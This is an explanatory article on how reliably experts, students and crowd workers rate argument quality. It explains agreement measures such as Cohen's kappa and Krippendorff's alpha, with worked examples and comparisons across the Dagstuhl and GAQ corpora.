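# How reliable are human and language-model judgments of argument quality?

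## What raters are asked to judge and how their agreement is measured

Argument quality is how good an argument is, either overall or on a named dimension such as its logic, persuasiveness or fairness to the other side. Researchers study it by asking raters to label or score arguments. The raters may be experts, students, paid crowd workers or, increasingly, language models. Developers use these ratings to train and test software that gives writers feedback, ranks arguments in a search engine or filters text. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) found 103 datasets of such ratings, more than 85% of them in English.

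Raters often contradict each other. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) had three raters score short texts from online debate portals from 1 (low) to 3 (high). One text argued that plastic water bottles should be illegal except in emergencies like Hurricane Katrina, because they pollute the land, hold nothing but filtered tap water, and earn the companies selling them a 1000% profit. The three raters scored its effectiveness (roughly, how persuasive it is) as 3, 1 and 2. One reader might find the exception for emergencies sensible, while another might object that the profit figure has no source.

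How much a conflict like this matters depends on how the raters understood the question and how often they would have agreed by chance.

### What makes an argument good

An argument consists of a claim, or conclusion, and one or more premises, which are the reasons for it. Writers often leave part of an argument unstated. In an example from Wachsmuth and colleagues, the writer states that everyone, including murderers, has a right to life and that an execution violates this right, but never states the conclusion that the death penalty is wrong.

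The same example shows why "good" has several meanings. A reader can think that the conclusion follows from the premises and that the wording is clear, but still reject the premise that murderers keep their right to life. Another reader may agree with the whole argument but think the debate about the death penalty depends on other issues.

Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and sorted their criteria into three main dimensions with eleven sub-dimensions. Adding overall quality gives raters fifteen things to score. Romberg and colleagues describe this taxonomy as the one researchers adopt most often.

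| Dimension | What it requires | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it | Local acceptability: the premises are worth believing. Local relevance: they count for or against the conclusion. Local sufficiency: together they give enough support. |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | The text persuades its target audience, or strengthens a view the audience already holds | Credibility: the author seems worth trusting. Emotional appeal: the text makes the audience more open to the arguments. Clarity: the language is correct and unambiguous. Appropriateness: the tone fits the issue. Arrangement: the parts come in the right order. |
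| Reasonableness (dialectic) | The text helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept | Global acceptability: the audience accepts that these arguments belong in the debate, and how the author puts them. Global relevance: they help people reach a conclusion on the issue. Global sufficiency: the text answers the objections one could expect. |

"Local" concerns the step from premises to conclusion inside one argument, and "global" concerns the wider dispute. In the bottle text, raters scoring local relevance judge whether company profits have any bearing on a ban. When they score global sufficiency, they judge whether the author deals with the obvious objections to a ban. Of the 304 texts that all three raters accepted as argumentative, only one got the top score for global sufficiency from a majority. It argued against the bottle ban and addressed the pollution problem by pointing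 to compostable bottles.

Two choices behind the table affect what a rating means. Cogency requires premises that are rationally worthy of belief rather than true, because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. Wachsmuth and colleagues also left out "strength" because it had no clear definition. They cite an old question from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman about whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to. Raters asked which of two arguments is "stronger" or "more convincing" must decide this for themselves, and they may decide differently. Wachsmuth and colleagues suspected that an earlier dataset of crowd judgments about "convincingness" had actually recorded effectiveness.

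The three main dimensions are also hard to tell apart. In the same corpus, scores for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness correlated at 0.84, 0.81 and 0.86 with scores for overall quality, and at 0.75 to 0.81 with each other. Arguments that are good in one way may tend to be good in others, or raters may form one general impression and let it influence every score. Correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

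Later projects have simplified the scheme or changed what raters judge. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, found that even trained linguists had trouble distinguishing all fifteen aspects. They kept four scores (the three main dimensions and overall quality) and turned the sub-dimensions into questions to guide the rater. Romberg and colleagues add a fourth family, deliberative norms, which covers qualities such as civility and concern for the common good. Other datasets record whether an argument would be suitable for a speech as it stands. All of these are called argument quality, but an argument that scores high on one may not score high on another. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, name this diversity of notions and the subjectivity of people's perceptions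 of quality as the field's two main hurdles.

### Scores and comparisons

Raters can answer any of these questions in two formats. In an absolute rating, they judge one argument on its own, giving a score or a yes/no answer. In a pairwise judgment, they choose the better of two arguments, sometimes with the option of a tie.

In the lecture slides *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, Wachsmuth illustrates absolute and relative judgments with an argument against the death penalty, that human justice is fallible and so there will always be a risk of executing the innocent. A rater might give this argument 4 out of 5. Or the rater might judge it better than a second argument, that nobody acts freely and so nobody deserves punishment even for the worst crimes. Wachsmuth says that comparing arguments is often much easier, though absolute ratings remain common and often work well.

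Absolute ratings require a scale, and each rater has to decide alone what a 4 means. Researchers choose the length of the scale partly by trial and error. Wachsmuth and colleagues began with four points, noticed that raters hardly ever chose 1 or 4, and moved to three. Lauscher and colleagues tried three-point and five-point scales, found no loss of agreement with five, and kept five. Averaging the scores also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which nobody has shown. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) give this as a reason to prefer pairwise comparison, in which raters only judge which of two arguments is better.

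Pairwise labels also lose information, since they show which of two arguments was judged better but not whether either is good. Turning many of these choices into a score for each argument requires a statistical model, most often the Bradley-Terry model.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree. The measurements can come from two raters judging the same argument or from one rater judging it twice. Validity is how well a measurement captures the quality the researcher wants to measure.

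Raters can be consistent and agree perfectly without measuring the quality they were asked to judge. Suppose a rater who favours the bottle ban is asked to score cogency, but gives a 3 to every text for the ban and a 1 to every text against it. She would give the same scores next month, and a second rater with the same opinion and habit would match her on every text. Their measured agreement would be perfect, but neither would have measured cogency. Artstein and Poesio make this point in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, the standard survey of agreement measures in the field, with the example that two witnesses to an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

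Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because if raters are inconsistent, some of them are wrong or the rating scheme does not suit the material. This is reasonable for tasks like labelling parts of speech, but it is contested for arguments. Romberg and colleagues hold that one argument can have several valid assessments, with no single correct answer. Their case is strongest for effectiveness. If the bottle text persuades one reader but not another, ratings of 3 and 1 may both be accurate. The case is weaker for something like local relevance, where it is less obvious why the answer should depend on the reader.

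Agreement figures also depend on how the raters worked. Artstein and Poesio repeat three requirements from Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis (the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences). The instructions must be written down and complete, the criteria for choosing raters must be explicit, and the raters must work independently. Raters will agree more if they discuss difficult cases or are old colleagues who know the purpose of the research, but an outsider with only the written instructions could not reproduce their result. The raters who produced the bottle scores, for example, had helped write the taxonomy and had discussed a trial round together before the guidelines were final.

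### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{number of items with matching labels}}{\text{number of items}}$$

Raters sometimes agree by chance, and how often they do so differs from study to study. Two people who toss a coin between "good" and "poor" will agree on half of the arguments. With three equally likely labels, they would agree on a third. An uneven mix of labels has a larger effect. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, 95% of items belong under one of two labels. Raters who assign labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

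Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the expected luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_A(k)\, p_B(k)$$

Here $p_A(k)$ is the share of items to which rater A gives label $k$, and $p_B(k)$ is the same for rater B. Their product is the probability that both would pick that label if each ignored the text and kept to their usual frequencies. The top of the fraction is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

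The table shows two ways that two raters could agree on 76 of 100 arguments when labeling each one good or poor.

| | Balanced labels | Skewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say good | 38 | 70 |
| Both raters say poor | 38 | 6 |
| A says good, B says poor | 12 | 12 |
| A says poor, B says good | 12 | 12 |
| Percentage agreement | 76% | 76% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 70.5% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.52 | 0.19 |

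In the balanced case, each rater calls 50 arguments good and 50 poor. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and κ is (0.76 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.52. In the skewed case, each rater calls 82 good and 18 poor. Chance agreement rises to 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.705, and κ drops to (0.76 − 0.705)/(1 − 0.705) = 0.19. The raters disagree equally often in both cases, but κ is much lower in the skewed case because they would agree more often by chance.

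Artstein and Poesio derive a formula that makes the drop easier to understand. When A and B rate the same number of arguments poor, κ is the share of the arguments A rates poor that B also rates poor, minus the share of the arguments A rates good that B rates poor. In the balanced case these shares are 76% and 24%, a difference of 52 points. In the skewed case, B agrees with only 6 of A's 18 poor ratings (33%) and says poor for 12 of the 82 arguments A rated good (15%), a difference of 19 points.

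Researchers disagree about whether the low figure is a defect of κ. Some statisticians call it a paradox that agreement can be high while κ is low. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent survey of agreement measures, describes an alternative called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and so tends to stay higher than κ when labels are uneven. AC1 is 0.66 for the skewed table and 0.52 for the balanced one. Artstein and Poesio defend the low κ. They argue that reliability is the ability to tell categories apart, so when nearly everything belongs to one category, the test is whether raters can agree on the rare one.

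The choice depends on what the labels are for. Someone who wants to filter out poor arguments should take the 0.19 seriously, because of the 30 arguments that at least one rater called poor, only 6 were called poor by both. The 0.19 matters less to someone who only wants to know what share of the arguments is good, since both raters called 82% of them good.

κ is also hard to compare across formats because it depends on how evenly the labels are split. In a pairwise task with the order of the two arguments shuffled, "the first is better" and "the second is better" will be about equally common. If there are no ties, chance agreement is close to 50%, and 76% agreement gives a κ near 0.52. Answers to a yes/no question about quality may split less evenly, so a higher κ for pairs may reflect better judgment or just a more even split of labels.

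### Partial credit on ordered scales

Plain κ counts a 2 against a 3 as no better than a 1 against a 3. For ordered scales Cohen later proposed weighted kappa, which gives every kind of disagreement a weight:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that got score $i$ from A and score $j$ from B, and $e_{ij} = p_A(i)\,p_B(j)$ is the share expected by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero when the scores match. Linear weights grow with the distance between the scores, $|i-j|$, and quadratic weights with its square, $(i-j)^2$. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, the formula reduces to ordinary κ.

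The same ratings can give very different values of weighted kappa, depending on the weights. Suppose two raters score 100 arguments from 1 to 3, each giving 30 ones, 40 twos and 30 threes, and they agree on 60 arguments. Unweighted kappa is 0.39 regardless of how far apart their scores are on the other 40. If all 40 pairs of scores differ by one point, kappa is 0.52 with linear weights and 0.67 with quadratic weights. If all 40 pairs are a 1 and a 3, it is 0.05 with linear weights and −0.33 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the weights.

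### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in its original form needs exactly two raters who both label every item. Most datasets of argument ratings have more raters than that, and most of those raters see only some of the items. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a measure for such cases, which starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the average difference between any two ratings in the data, regardless of which items they belong to. If two ratings of the same argument differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random, $D_o/D_e$ is 1 and α is 0. If raters never differ about the same argument, α is 1.

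The difference between two ratings is calculated differently for each type of scale. For unordered labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 otherwise. For numerical scores, it is the squared distance, and for ranks, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two. The bottle text got effectiveness scores of 3, 1 and 2, so the squared differences between pairs of raters are 4, 1 and 1, with an average of 2. Two scores drawn at random from an even spread of 1s, 2s and 3s have an average squared difference of only 1.33. If a corpus had that even spread of scores and raters disagreed this much on every text, its α would be negative.

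Krippendorff gives an example with four raters and twelve items in which 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. The calculation leaves out an item with only one rating, because there is nothing to compare it with, and uses all the other ratings. α is 0.74 when the ratings are treated as unordered labels, 0.82 when they are treated as ranks and 0.85 when they are treated as numerical scores, so, as with weighted kappa, a reader needs to know which version a study used.

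For two raters and unordered labels, α and κ are nearly equal. They differ slightly because κ estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while α pools all the raters' labels, so James is not quite right to call them mathematically equivalent. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two raters agree on six items out of ten, and α is 0.095 while κ would be 0.091. The gap shrinks as raters are added. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled approach for measuring reliability, since the aim is usually to find out whether other raters, with their own labeling tendencies, could reproduce the labels.

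Uneven labels lower α for the same reason that they lower κ, as in the corpus of Wachsmuth and colleagues. Hardly any of its texts rebut objections, so 231 of the 304 had a majority score of 1 for global sufficiency. All three raters gave identical scores on 44.7% of texts, the highest share for any of the fifteen dimensions, yet α was 0.27, the second lowest. Wachsmuth and colleagues report α for whichever two of the three raters agreed most, so even 0.27 overstates the agreement among all three.

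*Benchmark Evaluation for Tasks with Highly Subjective Crowdsourced Annotations* (2022) concludes that α may also be unsuitable for projects where many raters each label a small part of the data. In the project it describes, 104 crowd workers labelled pairs of sentences from US election debates as supporting each other, attacking each other or neither. The pairs included 103 test questions with known answers, and only workers who got most of these right could stay. Removing the test questions from the analysis lowered α from 0.43 to 0.24, although percentage agreement rose slightly, from 58% to 59%. The test questions were a small share of the items but had received over a quarter of all the labels, from workers selected for answering them correctly.

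### Intraclass correlation and rank correlation

When ratings are numerical scores, especially averages or positions on a continuous scale, researchers can instead use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. James notes that the ICC is well established in psychology and medicine but less common in language research, where people tend to treat continuous scores as categories.

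The ICC comes in several forms, and the right one depends on who rated what. ICC(1) is appropriate when each argument has its own random set of raters, as is common with crowd workers. If the same raters score every argument, the choice is between ICC(2), which measures absolute agreement and is lower when some raters are stricter than others, and ICC(3), which measures consistency and ignores differences in strictness.

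Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are rank correlations, which measure only how similarly two raters order the items. They suit questions about rankings, such as whether a language model sorts arguments from worst to best as people do, and Ocampo and colleagues use them for that purpose.

Two raters' scores can correlate perfectly, however, without ever matching. Suppose A gives four arguments the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, while B, who is stricter, gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation and ICC(3) are both 1, but ICC(2) is 0.77 and percentage agreement is zero. Some real raters are strict too. The one who gave the bottle text a 1 for effectiveness also scored it a point below the others on several other dimensions. Whether this matters depends on how the scores are used. A search engine that shows the best arguments first needs only their order, but a filter that rejects everything below 3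 would reject one argument based on A's scores and two based on B's.

### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe agreement between raters as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which called a κ below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

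A stricter convention comes from content analysis, where Krippendorff suggested in 1980 that values above 0.8 are good and that values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta brought this convention into computational linguistics in 1996, and researchers have aimed for those numbers ever since. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff proposed the 0.67 boundary very cautiously and later called even 0.8 a pretty low standard. After reviewing a decade of practice, they described deciding how much agreement is adequate as "little more than a black art".

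The balanced example above, with a κ of 0.52, has moderate agreement by Landis and Koch's convention but is unusable by the other. The skewed example, with the same 76% agreement, has only slight agreement by Landis and Koch's convention. The κ of 0.52 is also subject to sampling error. With only 100 arguments, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.35 to 0.69, which overlaps three of Landis and Koch's bands.

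A fixed threshold also doesn't reflect what the ratings are for. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations in which software learned well from noisy labels when the errors were random, but badly from quite reliable labels when the errors followed a pattern it could learn. So for training a model, the kind of disagreement can matter more than the amount. James reports a proposal to drop universal cutoffs for subjective tasks and judge agreement against a replication of the same task.

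### One rater or an average of several

A study can report how reliable one rater is or how reliable the average of several raters is, and the second number is nearly always higher. The two versions of ICC(1) show why. Write $\sigma_a^2$ for the variance that comes from real differences between arguments and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variance that comes from everything else. Then, for one rater and for the mean of $k$ raters,

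$$\text{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}$$

Averaging raters' scores preserves the differences between arguments and divides the noise variance by the number of raters. If a single rater has an ICC of 0.30, the mean of ten such raters has an ICC of 0.81, even though each rater is no more reliable than before. This works only for errors that raters make independently. If ten raters all favour the bottle ban, their average will be very stable but will keep their shared bias.

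Published agreement figures for argument quality include both comparisons between individual raters and comparisons that use group averages. The α values of Wachsmuth and colleagues compare one individual with another. Lauscher and colleagues took 200 texts from the same corpus, averaged ten crowd workers' votes on each, and calculated α between that average and the earlier expert ratings. A single crowd worker would probably match the experts less well than the average of ten does.

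## How closely people agree on the quality of an argument

Two corpora allow a direct comparison between types of rater. Within a single group of raters, α for overall quality ranges from 0.14 among crowd workers to 0.44 among experts. Even 0.44 is well below the 0.67 that content analysts want for tentative conclusions. Some papers report higher figures for the same texts, mostly because they compare averages of several raters or leave out ratings that disagree.

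### The Dagstuhl corpus

The bottle text comes from the most studied of these datasets, which Wachsmuth and colleagues named after a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It has 320 posts from online debate portals, 20 on each of 16 issues. An earlier crowdsourcing project had ranked posts on these issues by how convincing they were. For each side of each issue, Wachsmuth and colleagues took the five top-ranked posts and sampled five more from across the ranking. Three experts then scored the posts from 1 to 3 on all fifteen dimensions.

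The sampling probably raised agreement, because equally careful raters will get a higher α on a mix of very good and very bad posts than on a set of mediocre ones.

In a pilot, seven of the authors scored 20 comments using short guidelines, and their α was at most 0.22 on any dimension. Among the three who agreed best, α ranged from 0.23 for clarity to 0.60 for credibility, but seven people can form 35 groups of three, and with only 20 comments one of those groups may agree well by luck. The authors discussed the results, rewrote the guidelines and chose three people to rate the corpus. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) says these three were the ones who had agreed in the pilot, but the original paper says they were chosen because they were available.

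In the main study, all three experts gave the same score for overall quality to 44.1% of the texts, and at least two gave the same score to 94.4%. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite the high majority agreement as a reason to use the corpus for testing software. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only three possible scores, at least two of three people will often match by chance. About 50% of the majority scores were 1, 42% were 2 and 8% were 3. If three people scored texts at random in those proportions, at least two would match on about 90% of texts, but all three would match on only about 20%. The 44.1% is therefore better evidence that the experts were responding to the same thing.

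Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, measured how far each of the three experts was from the majority score. For overall quality, one expert was off by 0.14 points on average and the other two by 0.26 and 0.27. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so these figures understate how far the experts would be from an independent panel. Wachsmuth and Werner also trained a simple statistical model on surface features of the texts, such as length, spelling and pronouns. It was off by 0.36 on overall quality, more than any of the experts, but it was closer to the majority than one of the experts on five of the fifteen dimensions.

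### Students and crowd workers on the same texts

Crowd workers and students later rated the Dagstuhl texts. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) collected ten ratings of each text from a pool of 102 crowd workers, offering $0.10 per rating. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues recruited 108 undergraduates with no experience in the field and assigned ten texts to each. The students got simplified definitions. For example, they judged local acceptability by whether the reasons "are individually believable: they could be true".

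Romberg and colleagues brought the three sets of ratings together and calculated α without leaving any raters out.

| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.372 | 0.314 | 0.437 | 0.443 |
| Students | 0.230 | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.233 |
| Crowd workers | 0.099 | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.140 |
| Experts and students | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
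| Experts and crowd workers | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.143 | 0.180 |
| Students and crowd workers | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| All three groups | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.098 | 0.115 |

The experts' α is lowest for effectiveness, which fits the idea that persuasiveness depends on the reader. But the students' and crowd workers' values hardly differ between dimensions, perhaps because they agreed so little on any of them.

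Experts and students together have an α of 0.126 for overall quality, which is lower than either group has alone. An expert and a student must therefore agree less with each other than two students do.

Romberg and colleagues also calculated how far off a program would be if it perfectly predicted one group's average scores but was tested against another group's. On a scale where the highest and lowest scores are two points apart, a program that perfectly predicted the students' averages for overall quality would be off from the experts' averages by 0.686 points. One that perfectly predicted the crowd's averages would be off by 0.430.

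Those errors are very large. Wachsmuth and Werner tested a baseline on the same 304 texts that ignored the text and always gave the experts' average score from other topics, and it was off by only 0.45. Giving every text the same score would therefore predict the experts' scores better than the students' scores do, and almost as well as the crowd's. Part of the students' error arose because they scored more generously than the experts, giving more 3s, and a researcher could correct for that. But Romberg and colleagues also plotted the groups' averages against each other and found that the students' scores were effectively random with respect to the experts'. The crowd's averages at least tended to rise when the experts' did.

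### Why figures for the same texts differ

Anyone looking up human agreement on the Dagstuhl corpus will find values for overall quality from 0.083 to 0.55.

| What was compared | α for overall quality | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten crowd workers with the experts' ratings, 200 texts, simpler guidelines | 0.55 | Lauscher and colleagues |
| The two experts who agreed best | 0.51 | Wachsmuth and colleagues |
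| All three experts | 0.443 | Romberg and colleagues |
| Average of ten crowd workers with the average of the experts | 0.43 | Wachsmuth and colleagues |
| Students, keeping the three ratings that agreed best | 0.41 | Mirzakhmedova and colleagues |
| Students, all ratings | 0.233 | Romberg and colleagues |
| Crowd workers, all ratings | 0.140 | Romberg and colleagues |
| Everyone | 0.115 | Romberg and colleagues |
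| Students and crowd workers together, all ratings | 0.083 | Romberg and colleagues |

The α of 0.51 is higher than the 0.443 for all three experts because it covers only the pair who agreed most. The other two pairs must have averaged roughly 0.41.

The crowd's lower figure, 0.140, measures how well two crowd workers agree, and the higher one, 0.43, measures how well the average of ten workers matches the average of three experts. In the crowd study, Wachsmuth and colleagues compared their averaged figures with the experts' pairwise ones and concluded that the crowd handles the task almost as well as the experts. This comparison isn't fair, because the crowd's figures benefit from averaging while the experts' figures measure agreement between individuals.

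In the same study, Wachsmuth and colleagues ran a better test of the crowd's reliability by splitting the ten ratings of each text into two independent groups of five and comparing each group's average with the experts' ratings. For overall quality, α was 0.43 for one group and 0.28 for the other. For cogency it was 0.38 and 0.05, and for effectiveness 0.27 and −0.06. A researcher with only five ratings per text could therefore have concluded either that the crowd follows the experts fairly well or that it doesn't follow them at all.

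Lauscher and colleagues repeated the comparison on 200 of the texts with their simplified scheme and got 0.55 for overall quality, 0.48 for effectiveness and 0.48 for reasonableness. Simpler guidelines seem to have helped, but it is uncertain how much. Lauscher and colleagues give the earlier study's results as 0.38 for effectiveness and 0.13 for reasonableness, while the earlier paper has 0.13 and 0.33 for averaged ratings, so the numbers may have been put in the wrong columns. Simplifying a task also doesn't guarantee agreement. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* that crowd workers in one of IBM's corpora had an average κ of 0.12, even though they only had to say whether they would recommend an argument for a speech.

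The two figures for students differ because some ratings were left out. Some students didn't finish and others rated the wrong texts, so only 248 texts had at least three student ratings. For the 163 of these that had more than three, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. The students' α for overall quality was 0.41, close to the experts' 0.44, and on most dimensions the students appeared to agree with each other slightly more than the experts did. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues mention the selection and the clearer definitions as possible reasons.

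Keeping only the closest scores can inflate α considerably. Suppose four people score every text by picking 1, 2 or 3 at random. Their α is 0, but at least three of the four scores will be identical by chance for a third of the texts. If a researcher keeps only the three closest scores for each text, α rises to about 0.52 (using squared distances). If the researcher does this for 163 of 248 texts and the other 85 have only three random scores each, α is about 0.33. The inflation in the student data was smaller if Mirzakhmedova and colleagues chose three students per text and kept all their scores, instead of choosing separately for each dimension. Even so, 0.41 is poor evidence that students agree nearly as well as experts, and Romberg and colleagues' 0.233 is the better estimate.

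Romberg and colleagues found three argument-quality datasets whose creators had excluded raters for disagreeing with their peers. They criticise this practice for treating every difference of opinion as an error.

### GAQCorpus

The other corpus with both expert and crowd ratings is the Grammarly Argument Quality Corpus (GAQCorpus), by Lauscher and colleagues. Its 5,285 texts are debate posts, answers from Yahoo! Answers, and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Most of the texts are longer than the Dagstuhl posts. In the restaurant reviews, the star rating counts as the claim and the review as the argument for it. Raters used the same simplified scheme, with scores from 1 to 5. The experts were fluent English speakers with advanced degrees in linguistics, and the crowd consisted of 24 workers hired through the company Appen.

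Ng and colleagues' experts studied the guidelines, did practice tasks, met to discuss difficult cases and helped to revise the instructions over 14 pilot rounds. In the pilots, their α for overall quality was still only 0.33 for debate posts, 0.29 for answers and 0.34 for reviews. For the separate dimensions, it ranged from 0.16 (cogency of answers) to 0.41 (cogency of reviews), although the figures for reviews are based on just 50 texts.

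Some of these disagreements were about what the text meant. One debate post ironically defended a government's right to censor speech, arguing that if everyone believed what "Our Leader" says, "we wouldn't need those firing squads". One expert missed the irony and gave it 1 out of 5 for effectiveness, another thought the irony made it very effective and gave it a 5, and a third gave it a 2. The experts also disagreed about arguments on trivial topics, such as whether Batman is better than Superman. Some marked these arguments down because they thought the topic wasn't worth debating, while others marked them up because they thought it was hard to argue seriously about something silly.

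Romberg and colleagues calculated α for 538 texts that both experts and crowd workers had rated, which matches the number of debate posts with both kinds of rating. For overall quality, α was 0.254 among experts, 0.173 among crowd workers and 0.165 for both together. The gap between experts and crowd workers is much smaller than in the Dagstuhl corpus, and for cogency it almost disappears (0.175 for experts and 0.156 for crowd workers).

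When Lauscher and colleagues compared the average expert score with the average crowd score, α for overall quality was 0.53 for answers and 0.33 for reviews but only 0.19 for debate posts. The two groups seem to have judged debate posts by different standards. Individual noise can't be the main reason for the low figure, because averaging should have removed much of it, and the experts hadn't found debate posts unusually hard to agree on in the pilots.

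### Single sentences and student essays

Other projects have rated shorter or longer texts. For *Argument Mining*, Swanson, Ecker and Walker (2015) collected quality ratings for individual sentences to help build software that could find arguments in online discussions. Their dataset, UC Santa Cruz's *Argument Extraction Corpus*, covers gun control, gay marriage, evolution and the death penalty. According to *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022), it has 5,375 sentences with scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a reader can easily interpret the argument.

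A bad argument can be easy to interpret, but ease of interpretation and quality may overlap in practice. Fromm and colleagues trained a language model on convincingness scores from a different debate corpus, and its predictions correlated at 0.43 with Swanson and colleagues' scores for ease of interpretation. A model trained on sentences from Swanson and colleagues' own corpus reached only 0.48.

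Essays give raters more material to judge. Persing and Ng (2015) had six annotators score the argument strength of 1,000 student essays, defining strength by how many readers the essay would persuade. Wachsmuth and colleagues report that scores on the seven-point scale differed by at most one point in 67% of cases, and in their crowd study they call this "notable agreement".

Whether 67% is notable depends on how the scores were distributed. If raters used all seven points equally often, they would be within one point of each other 39% of the time by chance, and 67% would be a clear improvement. But raters often favour the middle of a scale. Suppose they gave the middle score to 40% of essays, each neighbouring score to 20%, the next ones out to 8% each and the two extremes to 2% each. They would then be within one point of each other 64% of the time by chance.

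Carlile and colleagues (2018) studied fewer essays in more detail. As Mirzakhmedova and colleagues describe it, two native English speakers marked the parts of each argument in 102 essays, scored how persuasive the arguments were, and rated attributes that might explain the score, such as specificity, evidence and eloquence. With only two raters, replacing one could change the agreement figure a good deal, as the gap in agreement between the best pair of Dagstuhl experts and the other two pairs suggests.

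### Are experts more reliable?

Experts have the highest α in both of Romberg and colleagues' comparisons, so they are more reliable in the narrow sense that they agree with each other more. It's less clear that expertise is the reason.

The Dagstuhl pilot suggests that knowing the field isn't enough to make people agree on argument quality. The seven authors, all argumentation researchers, reached an α of at most 0.22 before they discussed their ratings and rewrote the guidelines. Three of them then reached 0.443 with the new guidelines. Undergraduates with simplified guidelines later got 0.233 for overall quality. The pilot was small and used different texts and a four-point scale, so 0.22 and 0.233 aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign of a large advantage for experts who haven't yet agreed on how to apply the criteria.

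Practice may also matter. Each Dagstuhl expert rated more than 300 texts, which gave them plenty of time to settle on what each score means. Each student rated ten, and crowd workers rated about thirty on average. In GAQCorpus, 24 crowd workers produced ten ratings for each of 3,372 texts, or about 1,400 texts per person. Their ratings also came closest to those of their experts. Texts, scales and guidelines all differed between the two corpora, so practice is only one possible explanation.

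The Dagstuhl crowd ratings are evidence that the experts' agreement doesn't come entirely from shared training. If it did, the experts' ratings should not help predict what outsiders think. Adding the three experts to the ten crowd workers raises α for overall quality from 0.140 to 0.180. The thirteen raters form 78 pairs per text, and only three of these are pairs of experts, so the experts' agreement with each other can't account for the whole rise. A rough calculation puts the agreement between one expert and one crowd worker at about 0.21, somewhat higher than between two crowd workers. This is what we would expect if both groups were judging the same quality and the experts' ratings were less noisy.

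In GAQCorpus, by contrast, adding the expert linguists to the crowd lowers α slightly, from 0.173 to 0.165, so an expert and a crowd worker agreed less than two crowd workers did. This suggests that the linguists agreed with each other at least partly because they shared a standard that the crowd did not. The Dagstuhl experts must also have shared a standard that the students did not, since the two groups' scores were almost unrelated.

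Ng and colleagues give a different reason to prefer experts, which is that they distinguish better between the dimensions of argument quality. For debate posts, the crowd's average scores on the four dimensions correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.96, as if the workers had scored every dimension from one overall impression. The experts' scores were more distinct. This is suggestive, but the crowd's averages came from ten people and the experts' from at most three. Averages of fewer people contain more noise, which lowers correlations even when raters don't distinguish between the dimensions.

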